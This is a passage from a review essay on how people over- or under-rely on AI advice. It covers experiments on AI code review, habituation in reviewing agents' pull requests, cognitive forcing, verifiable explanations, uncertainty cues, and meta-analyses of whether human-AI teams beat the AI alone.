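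These acceptance rates may differ partly because rejecting a comment took more effort in some studies than in others. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers had to delete a comment to reject it, and they kept about 81%. Beko's developers had to state how they had handled each comment, and they reported implementing 73.8%. On GitHub, people could ignore the AI, and 85% to 87% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended without a reply. However, the studies also used different AI reviewers and different definitions of acceptance, so only an experiment that varied the default could confirm this explanation.

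The low rate on GitHub does not prove underreliance, because Zhong and colleagues did not establish which suggestions were right. People proposed exact code in 20.8% of the conversations they started, compared with 56.6% for AI reviewers, and may have done so only when they were confident. People and AI also reviewed different changes, and some projects may have switched on an automated reviewer that nobody intended to follow. Some caution towards AI suggestions may be sensible, because the ones developers adopted increased the size and complexity of the code more than adopted suggestions from people did.

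### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

AI agents also increasingly write the code under review and submit it as pull requests. A person decides whether to accept them, often without an AI's help. Overreliance here means approving an agent's faulty code, and reviewers might become more prone to it with practice.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes over time in how people review pull requests by AI agents, using GitHub records from about seven months of 2025. It covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half (p < 0.000001). Between the first and last tenths of people's reviews, approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The number of comments per review fell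 by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79.

Reviewers may have become careless, or good experiences with the agents may have taught them that more trust was justified. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, a decline in attention through repetition. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more code but inspect it as closely as before, whereas these reviewers wrote fewer comments. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most (ρ = −0.556).

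But the number of comments does not measure how closely someone read the code. If the agents' code improved, even careful reviewers would find fewer faults to comment on and approve more of it. Better code would therefore produce the same correlation as careless reviewing. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality and that all four main agents received updates during the period.

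They made several further checks, but none of them settles the question:

- Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers were therefore not becoming more lenient about everything, but an improvement in the agents would also have raised approval of the agents' code alone.
- The typical size of agents' pull requests did not change, but a change of the same size can be better written.
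- A regression for each reviewer linked approval to experience more than to the calendar date. But a reviewer's experience grows as time passes, and with a median of 17 reviews per person there is little data to separate the two.
- The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes the time before the reviewer started, so it could mean a longer queue instead of a slower or faster inspection.

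The rise was also clear for only one agent, GitHub Copilot, whose approval rate went up by 9.1 points (95% interval 5.8 to 12.3). The intervals for Devin, Codex and Cursor included zero. To demonstrate habituation, researchers could insert known faults at random points in a reviewer's sequence of pull requests and see whether the reviewer caught fewer of the later ones. They could also check whether changes approved later caused more bugs.

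Zhong and colleagues' records include 6,519 conversations in which a person reviewed an agent's code. These had 11.8% more comments than conversations about code written by people, but the count includes the agent's replies, so it does not necessarily contradict a decline in scrutiny. In one exchange of 16 turns, the agent offered to submit a separate pull request and then said it could not create one. Conversations may therefore be longer because agents are frustrating to work with, and their length doesn't measure how many faults reviewers found.

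In the same study, about half of the conversations about agents' code that ended after the first round of review led to a related change to the code, much the same as for code written by people. Another comparison counts all conversations, and finds that 17.5% of those about agents' code had ended with a related change after the first round, compared with 47.6% for code written by people. This understates how effective reviews of agents' code were, because about two-thirds of those conversations went on to another round.

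Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving it. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI's pull request, compared with 19.4% for a person's. The survey recorded what people believed they did at one point in time, so their answers could be sincere even if their scrutiny declines with repetition.

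Experiments have produced mixed results on whether knowing that an AI was involved changes reviewers' judgements. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, and the experiment randomly varied whether a short message said that the author had used AI. The message had no detectable effect on their ratings of the code or on how many comments they wrote, though some engineers may not have noticed it. Labelling the author as senior did raise their ratings of identical code.

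Two earlier experiments that Butler and colleagues discuss did find a penalty. At a large Chinese technology company, Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated engineers as 9% less competent if they had used AI, but the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. Huang and colleagues found that reviewers accepted code changes slightly less often when a label attributed them to a machine. Almost all the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code, so Butler and colleagues suggest that the penalty may fade where AI use is normal.

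Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions that the researchers had labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If this result holds, limiting the code's complexity may protect reviewers more than warning them that an AI wrote it.

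## Interfaces designed to make people check the AI

Some interfaces push people to examine an AI's answer more closely, whereas a label saying that an AI was involved leaves that decision to them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such interfaces in *To Trust or to Think*. They used cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they can adopt the AI's answer. They took the idea from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's first impression.

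For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. The analysis covered 199 people, who each used one or two of the designs below and answered 12 scored questions per design. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it failed to recognise that ingredient in the photograph and suggested replacing a different one.

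Some participants had no AI. Others saw the AI's suggestions at once, with an explanation that listed the ingredients it had recognised and estimated how each replacement would change the carbohydrates and flavour. The three cognitive forcing designs delayed the same suggestions and explanations in different ways: people had to answer first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the AI, or saw its suggestion only if they clicked a button.

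| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

The last row is calculated from the first two and the AI's 75% accuracy.

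Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance (p = 0.003), but much of it remained. When the AI was wrong, seeing its suggestion immediately lowered people's accuracy by 41 points compared with having no AI, and cognitive forcing recovered only 19 of those points. When the AI was right, cognitive forcing seems to have lowered accuracy by about 5 points. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gain and the loss almost cancelled out. Neither group came close to the AI's own accuracy of 75%.

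If p is the AI's accuracy, cognitive forcing improves overall accuracy at these rates when

19(1 − p) > 5p

that is, when the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. The case is weaker for complete answers, which also required the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of correct complete answers only from 3% to 9%, and the break-even point falls to about 56%.

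Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs. Only about 44 people used each one, so the study could easily have missed a 15-point difference in people's accuracy when the AI was wrong.

### Who disliked the designs and who gained from them

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the average ratings, on a five-point scale, only partly support this. People liked the cognitive forcing designs slightly less than immediate suggestions (3.62 versus 3.78) and trusted the AI slightly less when using them (3.72 versus 3.91), but neither difference was significant. People also found them more complex (2.95 versus 2.64), but not more difficult.

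The stronger claim is based on correlations. People who liked or trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. But this could happen even if everyone used the same design, because someone who trusts an AI is more likely to follow its mistakes.

The researchers also measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants at the median. Among high scorers, cognitive forcing reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. Among low scorers, acceptance fell from 50% to 37%, but the drop was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing mainly helps people who enjoy thinking and could widen the gap between the two groups.

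Their data do not establish that the effect differed between the two groups. When the AI was wrong, accuracy in choosing the ingredient rose by 21 points in the high-scoring group and 17 in the low-scoring group, and both gains were significant. For complete answers, the gains were 9 and 3 points, but judging by the published standard errors, a difference that large could easily be due to chance. The researchers checked whether the effect was significant in each group separately, which does not test whether the two effects differ.

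A dislike of effort also doesn't fully explain the ratings. People who enjoy thinking liked the forcing designs less (3.44 against 3.75) and trusted the AI less when using them (3.56 against 3.89), while the other group's ratings did not fall. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking noticed more of the AI's errors and gave lower ratings as a result.

### When checking is worth the effort

Cognitive forcing makes it harder to rely on the AI without thinking. Another approach is to make checking easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. People can accept the AI's answer at almost no cost, or make the effort to check it or do the task themselves. They choose to check when the benefits outweigh the effort. In simplified form, a person checks when

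eB > c

where e is the chance that checking will catch and correct an error, B is the value of a right answer, and c is the cost of checking.

Explanations may so often fail to reduce overreliance because checking them can take almost as much work as doing the task without them. For example, someone may have to read a passage to check an explanation about it. An explanation should help most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

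Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 731 people to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. Some people saw only the exit the AI suggested, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

The highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10, presumably because people could solve the smaller mazes almost as easily as they could check the path. If the paper's estimates are on a log-odds scale, as they appear to be, the odds of accepting a wrong answer in the larger mazes were nearly six times as high without the path as with it.

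Writing the same path out as directions ("left, up, right") did not reduce overreliance. The directions contained the information needed to check the answer, but people had to trace each step on the maze. The version that was easiest to check coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Each of them judged only about three wrong answers, so this does not prove that such a display would eliminate overreliance.

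Overreliance also fell in an experiment with 114 people when the bonus for a correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. Someone who expects the AI to be wrong one time in five, and can catch every error, gains an average of 0.2 cents per maze by checking when the bonus is 1 cent and 10 cents when it is 50. At the study's basic pay of 20 cents a minute, the smaller gain is worth less than a second of work and the larger one 30 seconds. By contrast, Google DeepMind's raters still overrelied on the AI's verdicts when they could double their pay. This could still fit the theory that people check when the benefit outweighs the effort, if checking a factual claim was too hard or the raters did not think they needed to check.

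The main analysis covers cases where the AI gave wrong advice, but the highlighted path also raised overall accuracy in the hardest mazes. Since most of the AI's suggestions were right, this gain cannot have come simply from people rejecting more of them. People also valued the highlighted path more than a written one. In a final experiment, 76 participants could give up part of a 100-credit reward for help from an explanation, and they gave up about 19 more credits for the highlighted path.

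The researchers predicted that highlighting would also reduce overreliance in mazes of 25 by 25 squares, but the effect was not clear. They suggest that these mazes were not hard enough. Without a way to measure in advance how hard a maze must be, their account can explain almost any result of this kind afterwards.

The meal experiment is harder to reconcile with the view that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. The AI's explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, and its errors came from missing one. Comparing a short list with a photograph to find the error should have taken little effort. Yet people who saw the explanation immediately chose the right ingredient only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 49% for people without the AI. The view could still hold if participants thought they had little to gain, because only the best performer in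 each batch received a bonus. But they may never have thought to look for a missing ingredient, in which case they couldn't have weighed the effort of doing so.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. Many explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, for example by highlighting the words in a film review that most influenced its verdict. A reader can see that the word "engaging" influenced the verdict and still not know whether the review is positive overall. But if an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and quotes a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can verify the answer from the quotation.

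Fok and Weld compare this with a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as finding a path through a maze. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a valid path to one exit doesn't verify the answer, because another exit might be closer. They predict that people would need to see the shortest path to all three. Verification can also work in only one direction. If the AI's path crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but another route to the same exit may exist.

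On this view, an explanation does not have to be faithful, that is, to describe how the AI actually reached its answer. An argument that the AI constructed afterwards can help with a single decision if people can check it, while a faithful account of millions of calculations would not help.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 tests from earlier papers. They judged that the explanations in five of these tests let people verify the AI's recommendations, and in all five, people with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. The same was true in three of the other 24 tests, but in those three, people also outperformed both when they saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence, without explanations.

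The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld apparently decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. They put Parrish and colleagues' single-turn arguments in the group that did not allow it, although these came with quotations from a story that people could look at for 90 seconds. They put Bowman and colleagues' chatbot in the group that did, although people there also had only a short time to check what they were told against a story. One difference is that people could ask the chatbot for the quotation they needed. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to measure how quickly and accurately people can check an answer with a given explanation, and then predict whether the explanation will help.

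Self-contradictory explanations also don't fit the theory well. In Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, contradictions were the most common reason people correctly rejected ChatGPT's explanations. A reader who notices a contradiction can tell that something is wrong but still can't use the explanation to verify either answer. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can expose an error this way, but expect this to be rare. The result counts against the claim that only verifiable explanations are useful. People may still need verifiable explanations to beat the AI, since the participants did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone.

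The written directions in the maze experiment help connect the two arguments. They let people verify the answer as fully as the highlighted path did, but had no measurable benefit. People need to be able to check an answer quickly, not just in principle, as Fok and Weld acknowledge when they describe verifiability as a matter of degree.

### Telling people that the AI is unsure

Few answers are as easy to check as a path through a maze. An interface can instead indicate which answers most need checking. The wording of an answer strongly affects whether people rely on it, as *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found by varying the phrase that introduced it:

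| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. Small differences therefore mean little, but the difference between the extremes is clear. People relied on a plain "I would answer it's" about as often as on "I'm fairly sure it's", so they seem to have treated an answer without a hedge as fairly confident.

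Phrases that express uncertainty help only if the AI uses them when it is more likely to be wrong. If it hedges at random, people will reject right and wrong answers alike.

In an experiment that Kim and colleagues published in 2024, beginning a chatbot's answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance. But a phrase or a number that expresses uncertainty doesn't show people why the AI is unsure or what they should check. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which cites that experiment, tested whether explaining the uncertainty would work better.

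The 208 participants saw eight claims from professional fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict and certainty score. One group also read an explanation of the verdict. Another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which pointed out where the evidence agreed or conflicted. The third saw only the verdict and score. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. Participants had five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

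| What participants saw | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty score | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| With explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| With explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdict (p = 0.164). People who read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty used its wrong verdicts 7 percentage points less often than people who read an explanation of the verdict, but they also used its right verdicts 5 points less often. If the judgements are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction in use of wrong verdicts is about −1 to 15 points, so the experiment does not rule out a useful reduction in overreliance.

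Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty confusing, and one example suggests why. The claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI correctly judged it false, with 31% certainty. One document had a headline denying that a professor had said this. The explanation cited the headline as evidence against the claim, but also cited a fragment of it, "will 'never generate' the energy invested", as evidence for the claim. A reader who trusted the explanation would have thought the evidence conflicted when it did not.

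The score could also mislead people. The researchers calculated it from entropy, a measure of how evenly the AI's probabilities were spread between the two possible verdicts, so it was not the probability that the AI was right. With only two verdicts, though, 31% certainty that a claim is false sounds like 69% certainty that it is true.

People used the AI's verdict more often when its certainty score was high (62.6%) than when it was low (46.5%). This could not help their accuracy, because the researchers had chosen claims on which the AI was right equally often at both levels. The same response would improve it if the AI were well calibrated.

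Warren and colleagues' data are too imprecise to support their other conclusion, that explanations need not cause overreliance when people have the evidence. Explaining the verdict raised use of wrong verdicts by 4 points, with an interval from about −4 to 12. That estimate is close to the increase that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found for explanations in question answering. Every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show what difference having it made. Participants also faced no penalty for choosing more research, whereas a rater who sends every doubtful claim for more research leaves the evaluation unfinished.

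The firmest result is about how much evidence people opened. Almost everyone looked at some, whereas most participants in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment never followed a link. Evidence that opens in the same window takes less effort to consult, so this difference is what we would expect if effort discourages checking, though the tasks also differed in other ways. People opened less evidence when they had an explanation to read instead.

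This experiment also produced the correlation of 0.425 between trust and reliance, reported in a paper that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints. That figure needs caution because Warren and colleagues also report negative correlations within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups used the AI's verdicts at similar rates, so it is hard to see how the overall correlation could be positive.

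### Warnings, highlights and withheld answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, compared three ways of making people more careful with advice from GPT-4o. The 400 participants each answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered first, then saw the advice and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right about half the time.

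A control group saw ordinary advice. A second group saw advice that ended with a reminder to verify it. A third saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth received reasoning that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the answer themselves.

On the logic questions, highlighting and unstated answers both made people significantly more likely to reject wrong advice. They also made people less likely to accept right advice, but not significantly. Only the reminder improved what the researchers call the appropriate reliance ratio on the logic questions, and no intervention improved it on the jars. No intervention significantly changed accuracy on either task.

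These designs also had drawbacks. People took significantly longer when the advice did not state its answer, and highlighting worsened their opinion of the advice. Highlighting has a more basic problem, because a model can assign a low probability to a word when there are several ways to phrase the same point, even if the substance is correct.

The ratio divides the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means they follow both equally often. But the ratio can rise when people merely become more sceptical. Suppose they follow 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, which gives a ratio of 1.33. If a warning cuts both rates by 20 points, the ratio rises to 1.5, although the gap between the two rates is still 20 points.

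This does not explain why the reminder helped people both accept right advice and reject wrong advice. But this was one success among six comparisons, it came from only two logic questions, and it did not recur with the jars. Google DeepMind's raters overrelied on the AI's verdicts despite repeated warnings. Bo and colleagues themselves expect people to stop noticing a reminder that never changes.

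They also count swapping one wrong answer for another as overreliance. Participants' first answers to the logic questions were wrong 64% of the time, so many of these cases probably did no harm. With the AI's advice, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 46.1%. If people had kept their own answer whenever it was right and taken the AI's whenever that was right, they would have scored 62.1%.

Fok and Weld object more broadly to judging reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, she should accept its answer when she is unsure. In the rare case where the AI is wrong, accepting its answer counts as overreliance under the usual definition, although she could not have known it was wrong. They propose judging reliance by whether the AI was more likely to be right than the person, given what she knew. An interface that teaches people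 to doubt an AI this accurate might reduce measured overreliance and still lead to worse decisions.

### Whose judgement comes first

Bo and colleagues had everyone answer before seeing the AI's advice because they wanted participants to engage with the questions, as a student might before asking a chatbot. They warn that showing the advice immediately can produce artificially high overreliance in experiments. But many raters do see the AI's work immediately, so the higher level of overreliance may be more realistic for them.

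A rater can anchor on the AI's judgment if she sees it first, or on her own if she answers first. Answering first protects her when the AI is wrong, but it can also make her keep her own mistake. If she scores an answer 4 out of 10 and then sees the AI's score of 8, she may move only to 5 even when 8 is right.

Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation after making their own decision. Their own experiment also suggests that this delay helps when the AI is wrong, but it does not show whether the benefit comes from committing to an answer or only from having time to think. In the closest comparison, the results of people who had to answer first did not differ significantly from those of people who waited 30 seconds without having to answer. With about 44 people per design, this is weak evidence about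 how strongly people anchor on their own first answers.

The jar estimates give some idea of how far people will move from a first answer. Bo and colleagues calculated the weight each person gave to the advice:

W = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

W is 0 when someone ignores the advice and 1 when they adopt it completely. If their first estimate is 400 and the advice is 600, a final estimate of 500 gives a W of 0.5. Where the advice differed noticeably from the first estimate, people moved more than halfway towards it in 60.7% of cases and adopted it almost completely in 32.7%. Answering first therefore did not stop the advice from strongly influencing most people, even though much of it was poor. Their average error was 45.7% before the advice and 47.0% after it.

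In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, by contrast, people kept their first answer about 70% of the time when the AI disagreed. The difference may be due to the task, since people are probably less confident in a guess about beans than in an opinion about a review. It may also be due to the advice, which was a bare prediction in one experiment and a fluent argument in the other. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's advice before answering, so neither can show how much answering first made people less willing to follow the advice.

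To find out whether the benefit comes from thinking or from recording an answer, researchers could randomly assign people to three groups that judge the same items. The first group would see the AI's advice at once, the second would have time to think before seeing it, and the third would have to record an answer before seeing it. If the second and third groups did equally well, the benefit would come from thinking. If the third group rejected more correct advice than the second, its members would be anchoring on their own answers.

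Whatever happens to raters' second answers, recording their first ones gives the developer who employs them a set of answers that are independent of the AI. The developer can compare or combine these without importing the AI's errors. In Google DeepMind's third round, majority voting improved the accuracy of unassisted raters but not of those who had all seen the AI's verdict. However, collecting first answers requires every rater to do the whole task alone before getting help, which is expensive when a code review takes 50 minutes.

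A developer could limit this drawback by asking people for their own answer first only where the AI is unreliable. In the meal experiment, cognitive forcing improved the choice of ingredient only if the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. Google DeepMind's AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences it was unsure about and about 92% of the rest. If a similar threshold applied to that task, asking for a first answer would help on the uncertain sentences and do harm on the others.

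## Do human-AI teams beat the AI alone?

When an AI is accurate enough, a developer may gain more by accepting its judgements than by redesigning the interface people use to check them. Many studies of AI explanations overlooked this option because they focused on whether people did better with the AI than without it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight such studies, and in all of them the AI alone did better than people who had its help. In one, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%.

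### Questions on which people could beat the AI

Bansal and colleagues gave human-AI teams a better chance of beating the AI alone by choosing questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. An AI that is much more accurate than people makes few errors for them to correct, and they are likely to make many of the same errors themselves. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 LSAT logic questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

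Each condition had about 100 people, who learned the right answer after every question. For the reviews, they earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, a score they could not reach by copying the AI. Some worked alone, and some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was either a review with its most influential words highlighted or a short written argument for an LSAT answer.

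On the beer reviews, the AI alone scored 84%. People scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. The AI made eight errors, so to reach 89%, people had to correct two or three more errors than they introduced. On all three tasks, every assisted group scored higher than both the AI alone and unassisted people.

Explanations did not add to this gain. On the beer reviews, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer scored 88%, no better than those who saw only its confidence (p = 0.24). Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, this raised accuracy where the AI was right and lowered it where the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, though, explanations raised accuracy by 5% where the AI was wrong. The AI made only eight errors in each set of reviews and seven on the LSAT questions,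 so other questions could give different results.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people explanations for both possible answers, but only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with the AI when it was unsure, but they did not become significantly more accurate. They still had to work out which of the uncertain answers were wrong, and the design did not help them catch the AI's confident errors.

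Two equally accurate judges cannot always help each other. If a person and an AI each get 84 of 100 items right, at least one of them will be right on 84 items if they miss the same ones, and on all 100 if they never miss the same one. With the AI's help, people were 20.1% more accurate than when working alone on the LSAT questions, but only 2.2% more accurate on the book reviews. Few of the book reviews that the AI got right were hard for people, so its advice could add little. According to the paper, the AI's errors on book reviews also overlapped strongly with people's, but this is hard to reconcile with the paper's earlier remark that most people got those reviews right.

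### What a hundred experiments show on average

Bansal and colleagues chose questions that favoured complementarity, so their results show that it is possible but not how common it is. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Of the 5,126 papers their search found, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 separate results.

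They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of about 2.3 points.

| Performance of people with AI | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
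| Same, in tasks that involve a decision | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, in tasks that involve creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where the AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Same, where people alone beat the AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but human-AI teams did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The benefit over people alone may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers found signs that studies showing it were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

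Raters mostly make decisions, such as whether a claim is true or which answer is better, so the negative finding for decisions applies to them more directly than the finding for creating content. The finding for creating content comes from only 34 results, and its interval includes zero. Writing a critique falls somewhere between deciding and creating. OpenAI's contractors wrote more thorough critiques with CriticGPT than without it, but not more thorough than those CriticGPT wrote alone.

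The biggest factor was whether people or the AI performed better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks. The AI was 73% accurate at both detecting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

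The AI's accuracy was the same in both tasks, so the difference must come from the people or from which items the AI got wrong. To reach 90% accuracy on the birds, people had to correct at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. But people who can recognise the bird may not need insight into the AI to correct it.

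### Why the average can mislead

The results varied widely. By the usual measure, 97.7% of the variation came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance in who took part. An average over such different tasks is a poor guide to any one of them. In the example above, people with the AI scored 4 points below the AI alone on hotel reviews. On birds, where people alone beat the AI, people with the AI scored 9 points above people alone. The average of the two is a gain of 2.5 points.

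The average shows that a developer can't assume a human-AI team will beat both the person and the AI working alone, but it also depends on which experiments researchers chose to run. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance, and their average effect (g) was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence on whether it helps to assign each case to the person or the AI based on confidence.

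The analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues cannot show why some teams did better, because experiments that differed in task type or in whether the human or the AI was stronger also differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average, and they suggest that researchers give these features less attention. But an average close to zero could hide a benefit when the AI is right and harm when it is wrong. Explanations had both effects in several of the experiments on fact-checking and question answering.

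### Newer systems and the chance to learn

Most of these experiments predate the wide use of chatbots. *Confirmation bias* notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which might suggest the problem was fading.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a larger follow-up from the same research group, does not support this. This meta-analysis, designed to update itself automatically, finds that people with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.53 across 1,955 results (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of these results could also be compared with the AI alone. In those, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, with a g of −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). This is lower than the −0.23 of 2024, but the intervals overlap too much to conclude that teams have become worse. The results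 also vary almost as widely as before.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, they argue that the experiments seldom gave people a chance to find out when the AI was reliable. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 items, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

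Compared with the better of people or AI alone, human-AI teams had an average g of 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but the data are compatible with no difference. The gap was wider in experiments that gave people explanations, where average g was 0.30 with feedback (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48) and −0.31 without it (−0.48 to −0.11). This fits the idea that explanations are useful once people have learned which kinds to believe.

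However, only 24 results come from combining explanations with feedback, and no experiment varied only the feedback. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot show that feedback caused the difference. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment beat the AI when they had both, but they did just as well without explanations.

Berger and colleagues also cite an objection by Hullman and colleagues that many experiments give participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the right answer. Poor results in such an experiment do not show that people are bad at using AI advice, but they are still relevant to a developer whose raters also lack that information.

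### Deciding case by case

A developer can automate some cases and send the rest to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) gives a method for deciding which cases go to people and how much of the AI's assessment to show them. The method applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as true or false.

The AI first gives each statement a calibrated probability x of being true. Anyone who always followed the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. For statements rated 0.2, they would answer "false" and be right 80% of the time.

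The researchers then show people these probabilities and measure V(x), the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see the value x. The AI should decide alone wherever

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

that is, wherever people who see the AI's assessment do worse than the assessment itself. The other cases should go to people. The table gives estimates from the first stage of the experiment for three levels of x.

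| AI's probability that a statement is true | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people who see this probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

The shape of V also determines how precise the displayed probability should be. Suppose half of the statements have an x of 0.24 and half have 0.81. If people see the exact values, they will be right on about 76% of the statements, the average of 73% and 79%. If they see only the overall average, about 0.53, they will be right on 62% to 64%. Precise values are best whenever V curves upwards. V may not curve upwards in other settings, for example if people stop trying when the AI is confident.

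Agarwal and colleagues call V a sufficient statistic because a designer who knows V can predict the accuracy of untested policies without knowing anything else about how people think. This works only if people's accuracy depends on the probability they see, and not on how it is worded or on which other cases the AI has already decided.

### The fact-checking experiment

The researchers tested this on statements that annotators had written from Wikipedia and labelled true or false. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. Participants saw the AI's probability that each statement was true, but no verdict or explanation, and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each right answer and a chance at another $20, which rose with their accuracy. After each statement, they learned whether it was true.

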